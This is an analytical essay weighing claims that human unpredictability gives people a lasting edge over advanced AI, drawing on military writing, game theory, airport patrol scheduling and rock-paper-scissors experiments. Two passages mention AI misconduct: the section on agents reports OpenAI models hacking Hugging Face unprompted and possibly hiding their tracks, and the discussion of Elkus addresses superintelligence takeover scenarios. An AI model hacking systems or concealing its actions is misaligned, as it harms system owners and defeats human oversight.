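# Human unpredictability as a strategic advantage over advanced AI

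## The claim and what it assumes

Some strategists and commentators hold that people will keep an advantage over advanced artificial intelligence because human behavior is hard to predict. They argue that a computer relies on patterns in past data, so it makes mistakes when people break those patterns by getting angry, following hunches or making choices that do them no good. The idea appears mostly in writing about war and command, but also in arguments over whether a far more intelligent AI could ever take control from humanity. Its defenders disagree about how widely it applies, and they are often defending different claims.

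### How its defenders put it

Boris Lopez gave one of the fullest recent versions of the claim in *A Case for Hybrid Counter-AI*, published in June 2026 on The Forge, a website of Australia's Department of Defence. The views are Lopez's own, not the department's. Lopez starts from Australia's limited funding. Its Next Generation Technologies Fund commits half a billion dollars over ten years, a fraction of what other nations invest. Lopez concludes that Australia cannot win by building better AI and should instead "convert the absurd into advantage" by learning to break other people's AI.

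Lopez proposes two ways to do this. In a "Data Desert", Australian forces jam sensors, spoof signals, keep silent and remove their doctrine from the open web, so that the enemy's AI has little to learn from. "Inverse Logic" instead floods the AI with false fleet movements, drones that imitate flocks of birds, and decoys that fit no category. Lopez reasons that a system built on probability will collapse when improbable things keep happening: each calculation uses more computing power, the AI falls into "analysis paralysis", and its owners have to go back to human decisions.

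Lopez offers no trial or simulation of either idea, and claims less for them than the slogan suggests, presenting them as a stopgap to give Australia time to build a proper counter-AI programme. Lopez concedes that an enemy AI might respond to erratic signals with aggressive, high-risk behaviour and speed up a conflict. The essay also describes an obvious counter to Inverse Logic, adversarial training, in which developers alter a model's inputs to fool it, then train the model on the altered inputs until they no longer fool it. Nobody in this plan needs to be emotional or irrational, because the absurdity is designed on purpose, and a machine could probably design it too.

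In *Artificial Intelligence versus the OODA Loop*, former US Marine officer Scott Ritter goes much further, predicting that a properly trained human decision cycle "will crush AI on the modern battlefield". The cycle was devised by John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot with a reputation for beating any opponent in training within 40 seconds. Boyd broke decisions into four activities: observe, orient, decide and act.

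Ritter's argument depends on orientation, the process of making sense of what one has observed. People orient by drawing on experience and temperament, and they can discard an old mental model when it no longer fits the facts. Ritter thinks a computer can't do this because its programmer's assumptions fix its model in advance. Experts can also recognise a pattern and respond without deliberating, which is why Boyd drew a line straight from "orient" to "act". Ritter calls this ability trained intuition and holds that no one can program it. With both abilities, a human force can spot something the enemy has missed, act in a way the enemy's model could not predict, and do it again before the enemy recovers. Ritter's example is the US Marine Corps, which in 1989 adopted a doctrine that let junior units act on their commander's intent without asking for approval.

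Two steps in this argument look weak. First, machines can readily skip from observation to action. Sam White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, describes military AI as flattening Boyd's circle into a line, "Predict-Act", in which software forecasts an event and triggers a response as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. White also warns that such tools remain open to deception and blind to rare surprises, a point on which White and Ritter agree. Second, the argument assumes that a computer is confined to what its programmer thought of. That fits software that follows hand-written rules, but it fits poorly with systems that work out their own way of playing, as some of the strongest do.

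Other writers make parts of the same argument. Shaheer Ahmad, also writing in The Forge in 2026, holds that no algorithm can forecast a war, partly because different people respond differently to the same political objective, as do the same people at different times. Ahmad cites the 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan, in which both governments departed from their established rules of engagement and, for the first time, fired surface-to-surface missiles at each other's military infrastructure. This is a fair example of the standard models failing, but by Ahmad's own account both sides became hard to read, and unpredictability on both sides favours neither in particular.

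In *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), Adam Elkus extends this idea to superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any person. Elkus criticizes stories in which such a machine takes over the world by manipulating people into serving it, replying that other people's minds are always "unpredictable, unknowable, and uncontrollable to some significant extent". Vladimir Putin planned the invasion of Ukraine with a small circle of loyalists, heard what his informants thought he wanted to hear, and badly misjudged how Ukrainians would respond. A machine that depended on human helpers would face the same problem. Elkus grants that this doesn't decisively refute the takeover scenarios, but objects that human folly in them always helps the machine and never hinders it.

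Margo Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever take part in a professional wargame the way an expert does. They have no personal grudge against the facilitator and have too much knowledge. People forget things, and Cohen points out that this is hard to imitate because it is unclear what pattern the forgetting follows.

The boldest forecast comes from Angus Fletcher, in *Why AI Will Never Defeat Primal Intelligence*. Fletcher, a professor of story science at Ohio State University, studied US Army Special Operators and concluded that the human brain is "smarter in volatility than AI will ever be". Fletcher argues that probabilities come from past events, so a machine that thinks in probabilities has nothing to work with in a new situation, whereas people can imagine what might happen and notice the one detail that breaks the usual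 rule. The evidence is a set of cases in which Operators acted well and AI malfunctioned. Cases picked that way can't show how often AI or people fail in new situations. They also concern how well people cope with surprise, which is separate from how well they cause it.

That puts Fletcher close to a better-known defence of human commanders that doesn't depend on unpredictability. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) and *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) also base their cases on judgment. An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, calls intuition a powerful guide to decisions and notes that people present it as an inherent human advantage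 over AI. Stanislav Petrov, the usual hero of arguments for keeping a human in the loop, also fits this defence. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts how he correctly disbelieved a Soviet computer's report of an American missile launch in 1983, which he did without trying to be unpredictable.

### Four premises

With the judgment argument set to one side, the claim about unpredictability needs four premises:

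1. Emotion, intuition and irrationality make people hard for AI to predict.
2. Being hard to predict improves results in conflict.
3. AI cannot be unpredictable in the same way, or make itself immune to unpredictability in others.
4. All of this will stay true as AI improves.

The conclusion needs every one of these assumptions. A chess beginner may be very hard to predict, even for a grandmaster, and still lose. If unpredictability does help, it may help the machine at least as much, because a computer can use a random number generator at any time, while people's choices are shaped by habit.

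Hardly any of the defenders assert everything on the list. Ritter comes closest, with unqualified statements about what no computer can do. Lopez thinks that confusing an AI is useful but calls the method a stopgap, and so doesn't claim that the advantage will last. Elkus and Cohen mostly argue that people are hard to model. Fletcher argues that the advantage is permanent.

### Random, irrational, new or merely unknown

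From here on, "unpredictability" means how poorly a given opponent can forecast an agent's next choice. It depends on the forecaster as much as on the agent. A poker player's next bet may be a mystery to the person across the table but obvious to someone who can see the player's cards. A claim that people are unpredictable is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who is forecasting and what information they have.

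Several quite different things can make a forecast fail, and the defenders tend to slide between them.

Randomness is the purest form of unpredictability. Suppose a convoy commander has two roads to choose from, knows that an ambush waits on one of them, and flips a coin. Even an enemy who knows all about the coin will guess the right road only half the time. Flipping the coin isn't irrational, and if the roads are otherwise equal, it may be the commander's best choice.

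Irrationality means acting against one's own aims, and it often makes a person easier to predict. If a man always takes revenge, even when it harms him, his enemies know how he'll respond to an insult and can choose when to provoke him. Cohen's player with a grudge against the facilitator may be irrational in this way too, since other players who know about the grudge can partly anticipate the player's next move.

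A novel tactic surprises for a different reason: nothing like it appears in the opponent's experience. It surprises only once. The favourite example comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, as retold by Hauptman (2023) in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had built a system to detect people and spent six days training it with a team of Marines. The Marines then made a game of evading it. In Business Insider's retelling, the robot sat in the middle of a traffic circle while eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling all the way, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree.

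The Marines had a goal and a shrewd guess about the system's weak point, which was that it had learned to recognize what a person normally looks like and not much else. Their behavior was neither random nor irrational, although people often tell the story as a triumph of human weirdness over the machine. Engineers could probably have fixed the weakness quickly by adding boxes and somersaults to the training footage.

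Private information is another source of surprise. A submarine that follows a fixed patrol schedule is fully predictable, but only to people who have seen the schedule. Lopez's Data Desert works on this principle. So does one of Elkus's examples, in which Uber and Lyft drivers secretly coordinated to manipulate the companies' pricing software into raising fares. The drivers were acting rationally in their own interest, but the software had no information about their agreement.

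Good judgment doesn't belong on any of these lists, because it doesn't make a commander hard to predict. A commander with good judgment picks the right action more often than others do, and a strong opponent may expect that action. In chess, for example, when one player captures a queen, the best reply is usually to recapture, and both players know it.

These distinctions matter because some sources of surprise stay useful longer than others. A fair coin is as hard to predict on the thousandth flip as on the first. A trick with a box works until the opponent has seen it, a secret works until it leaks, and a bad temper may help the opponent from the start.

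### What would count as an advantage

Here, a strategic edge means a better expected result against an opponent than the same person or army would get without the trait in question. "Expected" means averaged over luck, so one lucky win by a reckless general doesn't show an edge. Secrecy gives a weak army an edge if the army loses less badly than it would have with its plans exposed. Ritter predicts outright victory, which is a much stronger claim.

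The value of surprise also depends on the kind of contest. In a zero-sum game, such as two people playing poker for a pot, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so a move that confuses the opponent into a mistake can only help. Most real conflicts aren't zero-sum. In a nuclear crisis both sides can lose everything, so a confused opponent is a danger to the side that confused it. Lopez's worry that an enemy AI could turn aggressive under a barrage of strange signals is an example of this danger.

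An advantage is durable if it survives both improvements in the opponent's models and the opponent's adaptation to past encounters. It can survive one and not the other. Next year's software may detect a habit that is too subtle for this year's, even if the two sides never meet in between. The cardboard box could fail against the same camera after one afternoon of retraining.

### What "advanced AI" means at the end of 2026

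"Advanced AI" covers several kinds of system, and an argument that holds for one may hardly apply to another. The Marines beat a detector, a program that sorts images into "person" and "not a person". They did not need to understand how a machine plans or bargains to fool it.

Most people now think of language models when they think of advanced AI. Developers first train a base model to continue a piece of text, using an enormous amount of writing produced mainly by people. Further training, known as post-training, turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Because so much of the training text records what people chose and why, language models are the obvious tool for forecasting human choices, and anyone who says that people are hard for AI to predict has to account for these models.

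Agents are AI systems, now usually built on language models, that carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. They can behave in ways that no human colleague would. Cohen cites a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI models, which nobody had directed to do it, as a reason to keep such models out of wargames, because they may try to break the system and hide their tracks when faced with an impossible task. The example also counts against the premise that AI cannot be unpredictable, since humans may well fail to foresee what an opponent will do if it behaves abnormally by human standards.

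AlphaZero learned chess through self-play, meaning it played against copies of itself. It had the rules but no human games to copy, so Ritter's description of a machine limited to its programmer's experience doesn't fit it. An account in War on the Rocks reports that chess experts describe its play as full of "ferocious, unexpected attacks" on the opponent's king, and that it gives up pieces early for advantages that arrive much later. But both chess players can see the whole board, while an enemy commander hides as much as possible, so skill at chess is weak evidence of skill at bluffing.

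## What being hard to predict is worth in a contest

Game theory, the mathematical study of conflicts in which each side's best choice depends on the other's, can be used to calculate the value of unpredictability, which ranges from nothing to a great deal depending on the contest. Where unpredictability helps, it mostly limits how much a cleverer opponent can win. Humans and machines can both get this protection by using a coin or a die to make their choices.

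### Matching pennies

In the simplest case, a children's game, Alice and Bob each hold a penny and show one side at the same moment. Alice wins Bob's penny if the sides match, and Bob wins hers if they differ.

Suppose Alice guesses Bob's next move correctly with probability q, winning a penny when she is right and losing one when she is wrong. Her average gain per round is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1 pennies. She gains a penny every round if she always guesses correctly, and nothing on average if she guesses at random. If Bob shows heads 60% of the time, perhaps without realizing it, and Alice knows this, she can guess heads every time and gain an average of 0.2 pennies per round. Bob would then lose about 20 pennies over a hundred rounds.

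Bob can stop the loss by flipping his penny instead of choosing a side. Then q is one half, whoever Alice is. Even a superintelligence with a record of every flip Bob has ever made would only break even on average, because past flips carry no information about the next one.

Bob only breaks even too. Suppose Alice gets bored and shows heads every time. Bob could take a penny each round by showing tails, but his flipped coin lands on tails only half the time, so on average he wins nothing. To profit, he has to notice her pattern and stop flipping. Once he shows tails every round, he is as predictable as she is, and if she notices, she can switch to tails and take his pennies. Randomising guarantees a player an average result that no opponent can push lower. Any profit has to come from the opponent's mistakes, and in this game a player can't pursue it without giving up that guarantee.

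### The minimax theorem

The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann proved that a floor of this kind exists in any zero-sum game with two players and a finite list of actions for each. He published this result, the minimax theorem, in a 1928 paper on parlour games, which History of Information's *Von Neumann Invents the Theory of Games* treats as the start of game theory.

Let x be the first player's mixed strategy, meaning a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities. Let y be the opponent's mixed strategy, and let E(x, y) be the first player's average winnings when the two meet. Then there is a number v, called the value of the game, such that

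$$\max_x \min_y E(x,y) = \min_y \max_x E(x,y) = v$$

On the left-hand side, the first player announces a mixed strategy and the opponent picks the best reply to it. On the right-hand side, the opponent announces first. The two sides are equal, so announcing first is no disadvantage. A player who has found the right odds can publish them and still win at least v on average. In matching pennies, v is 0 and the right odds are 50:50.

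Williams (1954), in *The Compleat Strategyst*, a RAND Corporation primer for readers without mathematical training, explained that a player can let the enemy study every past move and even learn the odds behind them, and needs to hide only the next choice. Rolling a die at the last moment hides that choice completely, because even the player doesn't know it before the roll.

In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains nothing from a perfect model of someone who chooses moves at random with the right probabilities. Such a player needs to keep much less secret than defenders of human unpredictability usually suppose. They argue that an AI will fail because it cannot build a good model of a person.

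### Guarding two sites

The best odds for a random choice are often uneven. Suppose a guard has two sites to protect, worth 3 and 1, but can cover only one each night. An attacker who strikes the uncovered site takes everything in it.

If the guard covers the richer site with probability p, the average loss is 3(1 − p) from an attack there and p from an attack on the poorer site. A clever attacker will choose the site with the larger average loss, so the guard does best by making the two losses equal. Solving 3(1 − p) = p gives p = 3/4, and the guard then loses 0.75 a night on average, wherever the attacker goes.

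Now suppose the guard chooses a site by flipping a coin. The richer site is unguarded half the time, so the attacker goes there every night and the average loss doubles to 1.5. The guard would do better to stand at the richer site every night, which is completely predictable but loses only the poorer site, worth 1.

The guard who is hardest to forecast does worst of the three. An attacker who always bets that the guard will be at the richer site forecasts the three-quarters guard correctly 75% of the time but gains nothing from the forecast. Nobody can forecast the coin-flipper correctly more than half the time, yet the coin-flipper loses twice as much as the three-quarters guard. The relevant measure is exploitability, the amount that a best-responding opponent can gain from a strategy's departures from equilibrium. It is 0 for the three-quarters guard, 0.25 for the guard who never moves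 and 0.75 for the coin-flipper.

A guard who carelessly follows his moods will do well only if they happen to send him to the richer site three nights in four. Once he spends more than 25 nights in a hundred at the poorer site, each extra night there adds 0.03 to his average loss.

Williams finds that the attacker in the same game should also mix, striking the *poorer* site three times out of four because the guard is usually at the richer one. More generally, if the sites are worth H and L, with H the larger, the guard should cover the richer one with probability H/(H + L), for an average loss of HL/(H + L). Iqbal, Chappell and Abbott (2025) derived formulas for any number of sites and defenders, assuming that the attacker moves second and knows the defender's odds.

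If two sites are worth 100 and 1, a guard who can protect only one at a time should stand at the richer one about 99% of the time. The guard then loses 0.99 on average, compared with 1 for always staying there, so unpredictability reduces the loss by about 1%. Choosing a site by coin flip would lose 50. When one target matters far more than the rest, the sensible defence is nearly predictable, and an enemy gains very little from knowing this.

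### When surprise is worth nothing

The benefit of mixing varies greatly from game to game. The table shows the best result a player can guarantee by making one fixed choice, which a good opponent will foresee, and the best they can guarantee by mixing. Every game except matching pennies comes from Williams.

| Game | Fixed choice | Best mix |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | Lose 1 penny | Break even |
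| Guarding sites worth 3 and 1 | Lose 1 | Lose 0.75 |
| Choosing which of two bombers carries the bomb, when a fighter will attack one of them | Bomb carrier survives 80% of the time | Bomb carrier survives about 87% of the time |
| A finger-matching game played for drinks | Win 10 cents | Win about 41 cents |
| A couple choosing a campsite | 3,000 feet | 3,000 feet |

In the campsite game, Ray likes heights and Dotty likes valleys. Ray picks a road running east to west, Dotty picks one running north to south, and they camp where the two cross. One of Ray's roads never drops below 3,000 feet at any crossing, and one of Dotty's never rises above it. Each can announce that road in advance, and the other can't use the information to do better. Game theorists call this a saddle-point, and in a game that has one, hiding one's choice is worth nothing against a competent opponent.

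Chess belongs in this group. Williams notes a mathematical proof that every two-player zero-sum game has a saddle-point if both sides know everything that has happened so far. So there is a perfect way to play chess, though Williams did not know what it was, and a player could publish it beforehand without losing anything. An expert who is surprised by one of AlphaZero's sacrifices could in principle have worked it out from the board. Poker is different because the players hide their cards, and Williams has no doubt that good poker requires mixing.

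In large games, a player who sticks to the right mix can also profit from the opponent's mistakes. In matching pennies and the two-site game, once one side plays the right mix, the other side can't change the average result. Bigger games contain options that are mistakes, and an opponent who picks one does worse on average even against a player who isn't trying to exploit anybody. In one game with three options a side, Williams shows that a single bad choice doubles the average loss of the player who makes it, from 5/3 to 10/3. An AI that plays close to equilibrium can therefore beat people without predicting them, and being hard to model doesn't protect them from this.

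### Anyone can roll a die

Williams suggests several practical sources of chance. A coin gives even odds, a die or a pack of cards gives many others, and the second hand of a watch can supply a number from 0 to 59 if nobody has looked at it recently. The guard with two sites could draw a card each evening and go to the poorer site only on a spade. For larger problems, people could use printed tables of random digits, generated by what Williams describes as a sort of electronic roulette wheel. People should avoid making up the sequence themselves, because habit and a taste for order creep in. Experiments on human randomness have tested this.

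Computers have the same options. Ordinary software can turn a short starting number into a long series that looks random. For more security, a computer can take its numbers from a hardware device that measures physical noise.

Playing matching pennies at random guarantees breaking even on average, whether the player is a person with a die or a machine with a noise chip, so neither can expect to win anything from the other. This counts against the idea that AI can't be unpredictable in the way people are. Random play may be easier for the machine, because a person has to remember to roll the die and then follow the result.

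Choosing moves by rolling a die is the most reliable protection a person has, because it lasts. But it gives the person no advantage over a machine that also rolls dice.

### Patterns are harder to find than to avoid

It is easy to randomise one's own choices, but it can be arbitrarily hard to notice that someone else's are not random. *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* (Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia, 2015) builds a mathematical account of randomness on this difference.

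Suppose Alice wants to know whether Bob is really flipping his coin. If he is just alternating heads and tails, she will count half of each and miss the pattern. Counting pairs of moves exposes it, because two heads in a row never occur. Bob can respond with a longer cycle in which all four pairs turn up equally often. Alice can count blocks of three moves, four moves or any other length, but some patterns will still get through. Pavlovic and colleagues give the example of writing the counting numbers in binary, end to end: 0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. In the long run, every block of a given length appears as often as it would by chance, yet anyone who knows the recipe can predict every digit. Bob could also really flip the coin on even turns and alternate on odd ones, so that Alice would have to think of looking at every other move.

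Pavlovic and colleagues say a sequence has a pattern if a computer program shorter than the sequence can produce it. One line of code can print forty alternating digits, but a program that prints forty random digits has to list them all. In principle, Alice could test every possible program against Bob's record, running each for a few steps at a time so that one that never finishes doesn't hold up the others. She would eventually find any regularity that a program can express, but in practice the search soon requires more computing than is feasible.

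No theorem guarantees that a better AI will find the pattern in a person's choices, because some patterns are too well hidden for any realistic search to find. This gives some support to the view that unpredictability helps people against AI, but experiments would have to show whether human habits are hidden that well.

Much of the analysis, though, counts against a human advantage. Pavlovic and colleagues stress that players with different amounts of computing power will recognise different things as random. A habit that looks like noise to a simple program may be obvious to a stronger one. Machines can also hide patterns in their choices, and a person who just looks at those choices has little chance of finding a flaw that is at all complicated.

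Trying to predict an opponent is also risky. A long record contains many coincidences, and a player who mistakes one for a pattern and bets on it gives up a guaranteed minimum expected payoff for nothing. A person who chooses moves by flipping coins could, in principle, lead an overconfident AI into this mistake, but would have to notice it and stop flipping to profit from it.

### Random patrols at an airport

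Police at Los Angeles International Airport have put the theory to use. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and a terrorist could study their routine before choosing where to strike. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that the police used to alternate checkpoints, so that one open today would be closed tomorrow. Security officials knew that people who write schedules by hand fall into patterns, and the police asked for a way to randomise theirs.

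A group at the University of Southern California that included the computer scientist Milind Tambe developed ARMOR, software that began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and dog-team patrols that November. *AI for Social Impact* (2020), a later review of the group's work, describes ARMOR as, to the group's knowledge, the first deployed use of game theory for security operations.

*Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) explains how the airport's software randomizes police deployments. Airport experts first put a value on each possible attack, based on the damage it would do and the chance that a checkpoint would catch it. They do this separately for several types of attacker, since a well-financed terrorist and a petty smuggler want different things. The software then calculates how often to use each deployment to get the best average result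 for the police, assuming that each attacker has watched long enough to learn the odds but can't know today's draw. Suppose there are three roads and enough officers for two checkpoints. If roads A and B lead to valuable targets and C doesn't, the software might choose A and B 70% of the time and each of the other two pairs 15% of the time. It then draws a schedule at random using those odds. In the largest version, for the dog teams, the police had 784 possible deployments.

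In a Stackelberg game, one side (the leader) commits to a plan and the other (the follower) observes it before acting. Committing openly can help the leader when the game is not zero-sum, as in the airport game, where a terrorist may gain publicity even from being caught. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, the leader scores higher with option A than with B whatever the follower does. Without a commitment, the follower expects A and responds in a way that leaves the leader with 2. If the leader instead commits to a coin flip between A and B, the follower's best response changes and the leader averages 3.5. Committing to B alone gives the leader 3. In both cases the leader gains by making the plan *easier* to predict. These gains depend on the follower observing the commitment, and *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) examines how the best plan can change if both sides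 choose at the same moment.

In simulations, Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's weighted odds with a policy that gave every option an equal chance. On one Friday, three dog teams on ARMOR's odds scored 1.37, while six teams on the equal-chance policy scored −1.47. The three teams did better because they were more often where an attack would do the most harm. However, the scores come from the same model that ARMOR was built to optimise, so they are evidence that weighting matters if the experts' values are right, but not that the airport became safer.

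Evidence from the field is thinner. Officers made several arrests at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, typically of people trying to bring weapons in by car, but there was no comparison group, and Pita and colleagues don't attribute the arrests to the schedule. Attacks on airports are too rare to measure how many a schedule prevents. The airport police became harder to predict by letting a computer choose their schedule, and their internal evaluations satisfied them enough to keep using ARMOR for another ten years. Related programs went on to schedule US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols, and according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016), researchers eventually ran a large field test on the Los Angeles Metro.

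### Where the guarantee runs out

A floor can be very low. Williams describes a stranger on a Mississippi riverboat who invites a passenger called Steve to call heads or tails. The stranger pays $30 if he calls tails and Steve calls heads, pays $10 if the calls are the other way round, and collects $20 if they match. Steve's best plan is to call heads three times in eight, and he still loses an average of $1.25 a round, even though the terms sound fair. Neither cunning nor randomness can fix a game whose terms favour the other side. Similarly, a second guard would cut the loss in the two-site example from 0.75 to zero. Unpredictability can help a weaker army get the most out of what it has, but the army may still lose.

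Extra players weaken the protection too. Suppose three people show pennies and the odd one out pays 1 to each of the others. If all three flip fairly, everyone breaks even on average. But if two secretly agree to always match each other, the third can never win. Even with a perfectly fair coin, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses 1 per round on average. This could matter in a contest with AI systems if several of them could coordinate.

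When interests partly overlap, concealment can hurt both sides. In one of Williams's examples, Blue can guarantee winnings of about 2.4 by playing safe, and Red can hold losses to 3.25. If the two players openly agree on a pair of moves instead, Blue wins 6 and Red loses nothing. Each must rely on the other to make the agreed move, so unpredictability would ruin the deal. Crises between nuclear powers are somewhat like this.

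All these results are also averages. The guard may still lose the richer site on a particular night, and a good average matters little if that loss would be ruinous. Williams concedes this and adds that the game will probably stop being zero-sum once the payoffs reflect a fear of ruin.

The theorem covers only the actions someone has thought to list. A guard who has worked out perfect odds for guarding each of two doors has no protection against an attacker who comes through the roof. The Marines with the cardboard box beat DARPA's detector in much the same way. A far more intelligent AI probably couldn't predict a person's dice rolls, but it might well find a move the person had never considered.

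Finally, unpredictability burdens one's own side. ARMOR's first schedules for the dog teams specified everything, and officers disliked them because they left no room to respond to events. The researchers loosened the schedules and also let officers force or forbid a particular checkpoint, for instance after a tip-off, with a warning if the change would badly distort the odds. Planned randomness keeps the burden manageable because everyone on the same side can know the odds and, after the draw, the schedule. A commander whose unpredictability comes from temper or impulse can't tell staff and allies what to expect, so they have to guess, as the enemy does.

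## How well people randomise against an opponent that learns

A person who follows a die gives an opponent nothing to exploit, but defenders of human unpredictability mean people choosing for themselves. For almost ninety years, psychologists and engineers have studied how random such choices are. Their favourite tests are matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium strategy is to pick every option equally often and without any pattern. Most people can't keep this up, though professional athletes do better. Quite simple programs can beat most people, but rarely by a wide margin.

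### Sixteen bits of memory

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Laboratories built a machine from relays (electrical switches) that played matching pennies against people. His paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot*, presents it as a step towards computers that could adjust to the changing needs of the telephone industry's many customers. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler version with about half as many relays.

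Shannon explained the rules in a 1953 memo, which Boing Boing's *can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes at length. The machine wins by matching the player's choice. It tracks three facts about the last two rounds: whether the player won or lost the earlier one, whether the player then repeated or switched, and whether the player won or lost the later one. For each of the eight possible combinations, it stores what the player did next on the two most recent occasions. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts the player will do it again. Otherwise it chooses at random.

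Suppose Bob has just lost with heads, switched to tails and lost again. The machine looks up what he did after the last two times he lost, switched and lost. If he switched again both times, the machine predicts another switch and shows heads. If Bob stays with tails instead, he wins the round, and the machine will choose at random the next time he is in that situation, because his last two choices there now differ.

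The machine stored two choices for each of eight situations, which took 16 bits of memory. With those 16 bits, it beat everyone who played against it, according to a book review in the South China Morning Post.

Hagelbarger's machine, SEER, used the same eight situations, but defined by its own play. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes its rules. For each situation, SEER kept a running score of whether repeating or switching would have won. The score was limited to between −3 and 3, so a player's old habits soon stopped affecting it. If SEER had won its last two rounds in a situation, it followed the score. If it had won one of the two, it followed the score three times in four, and if it had lost both, it chose at random.

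In *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) report that the program SEER won 5,218 of 9,795 plays against people. That is 53.3%, a net gain of about 6.5 pennies per hundred rounds. The edge is small but too large to be luck, since a machine that flipped coins would win between 4,800 and 5,000 of that many plays about 95% of the time.

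Shannon knew that his machine did not play the way game theory recommends. His memo, reproduced in LiteratePrograms' *Mind reading machine (AWK)*, opens by comparing von Neumann's approach to the game with that of Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote a story in which a character wins by reading opponents. Shannon's machine is closer to Poe's method, so it loses the equilibrium guarantee whenever it bets on a pattern. A player who knew the rules could exploit this. Whenever the record for a situation shows the same action twice, the player does the opposite and is certain to win. The next time that situation comes up, the machine chooses at random, and the player repeats their latest action so that the record again shows the same action twice. Certain wins alternate with even chances, so the player wins three rounds in four on average. But the player would first have to work out the rules, and then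 keep track of eight separate records in their head.

Another machine can do it more easily. Bell Labs connected the two machines for several thousand games, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and got an average score of 113 to 87 over 200 rounds. They also wrote a predictor that searches the opponent's whole history for stretches resembling the latest moves, and it beat Shannon's design by about 114 to 86. A program that predicts from patterns also produces patterns in its own moves, which a program with more memory can detect.

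### The habits that give people away

People commonly err by favouring certain sequences over others, as an attempt to prove telepathy showed. Poundstone, in *You Don't Need ESP to Predict Behavior*, describes a 1937 radio series in which the Zenith Radio Company asked listeners to pick up telepathically sequences, such as heads and tails, that a roulette wheel had just produced. The guesses were right so often that they looked like evidence of extrasensory perception. Louis Goodfellow, a psychologist who helped run the test, realised that the wheel had happened to produce sequences that people like, and he could predict what the audience would guess.

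Choosing between heads and tails, nearly four-fifths of listeners began with heads. After that they mixed the two, avoiding both long runs and perfect alternation. Their most common pattern, HHTHT, appeared almost thirty times as often as TTTTT, although a fair coin produces both equally often. HHTHT switches sides at three of its four steps, while a fair coin switches at two on average. People seem to switch too much because a run of tails doesn't look random to them.

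Players in a contest also react to the last result. The best-known habit is "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating a choice that won and dropping one that lost. In *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* (Dyson, Wilbiks and colleagues, 2016), people played 225 rounds against a computer that chose at random. After a win, their next moves showed no significant pattern. After a loss or a draw, they tended to switch. Losers leaned towards the move that their last one would have beaten, for instance from rock to scissors. After a draw, players leaned the other way, from rock to paper. Once they had started moving in one direction, they were likely to continue.

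These effects were small, perhaps partly because the computer never exploited them. *Variability in competitive decision-making speed and quality against exploiting and exploitative opponents* reports a larger one. Its 36 players changed their move after 77.2% of losses, compared with the 66.7% expected from random play. If they split their changes evenly between the other two moves, an opponent who knew about the habit could win about 16 more rounds than they lost in every hundred that followed a player's loss. The players repeated a winning move 36.7% of the time, too close to the expected 33.3% to rule out chance.

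By contrast, people hardly favour any particular move. Dyson's players chose rock 35.6% of the time, which is not significantly more than a third. A program that only counted moves would therefore have little basis for predicting the next one, because the useful information is in the order of the moves.

### Programs that learn one player's habits

The habits also vary from person to person. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits*, Arai, Jacob and colleagues (2025) averaged the responses of several hundred players over whole games. Most of the averages were near one third, as they would be if everybody had played at random. Individual players were much less even, so a program does better if it learns about its particular opponent.

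Tian and colleagues did this by modelling how far ahead a player reasons. In their version of matching pennies, the program hides treasure on the left or right and the player picks a side to dig. A player who expects the program to repeat itself digs where the treasure was last time. A player who thinks one step further expects the program to avoid the spot where he last dug, so he switches sides. Each further step adds a layer of "he thinks that I think", but with only two sides, the reasoning returns to its starting point after four steps. At any given moment, a player at any level either repeats his last choice or switches.

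The program therefore only has to learn how a player tends to move between levels after a win and after a loss. It starts with many possible descriptions of these tendencies, and after each round it gives more weight to those that fit the player's latest choice. It then picks its best reply, but occasionally makes the opposite choice to hide its method.

Thirty volunteers each played 150 rounds against this program and 150 against one that hid the treasure at random, without knowing that the two differed. The learning program beat 27 of them. The random one roughly broke even, as it should in theory. Tian and colleagues also simulated players who followed the model exactly, and the learning program won from them only slightly faster than from the volunteers.

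*Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that combined several simple predictors. One forecast the player's next move from the last move, another from the last two, and so on up to five, or ten in some games. Before each round, the program checked which predictor would have scored best recently, usually over the last five rounds, and followed that one, so it could switch predictors when the player changed tactics.

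Fifty-two students at Zhejiang University each played 300 rounds against the program and earned money for points. The program beat more than 95% of them. One student lost 198 rounds, drew 55 and won 47. A student who beat the program did so by four rounds, a margin that could easily be luck. No single predictor worked best against everyone.

Arai and colleagues ran a larger test online and found a smaller margin. After excluding people who clicked too fast to be thinking or left long gaps, they had 298 players with complete 300-round games. The players faced a small neural network that updated after every round, and on average they finished 15.4 wins behind. The standard deviation was 28.1, so a good many players must have come out ahead.

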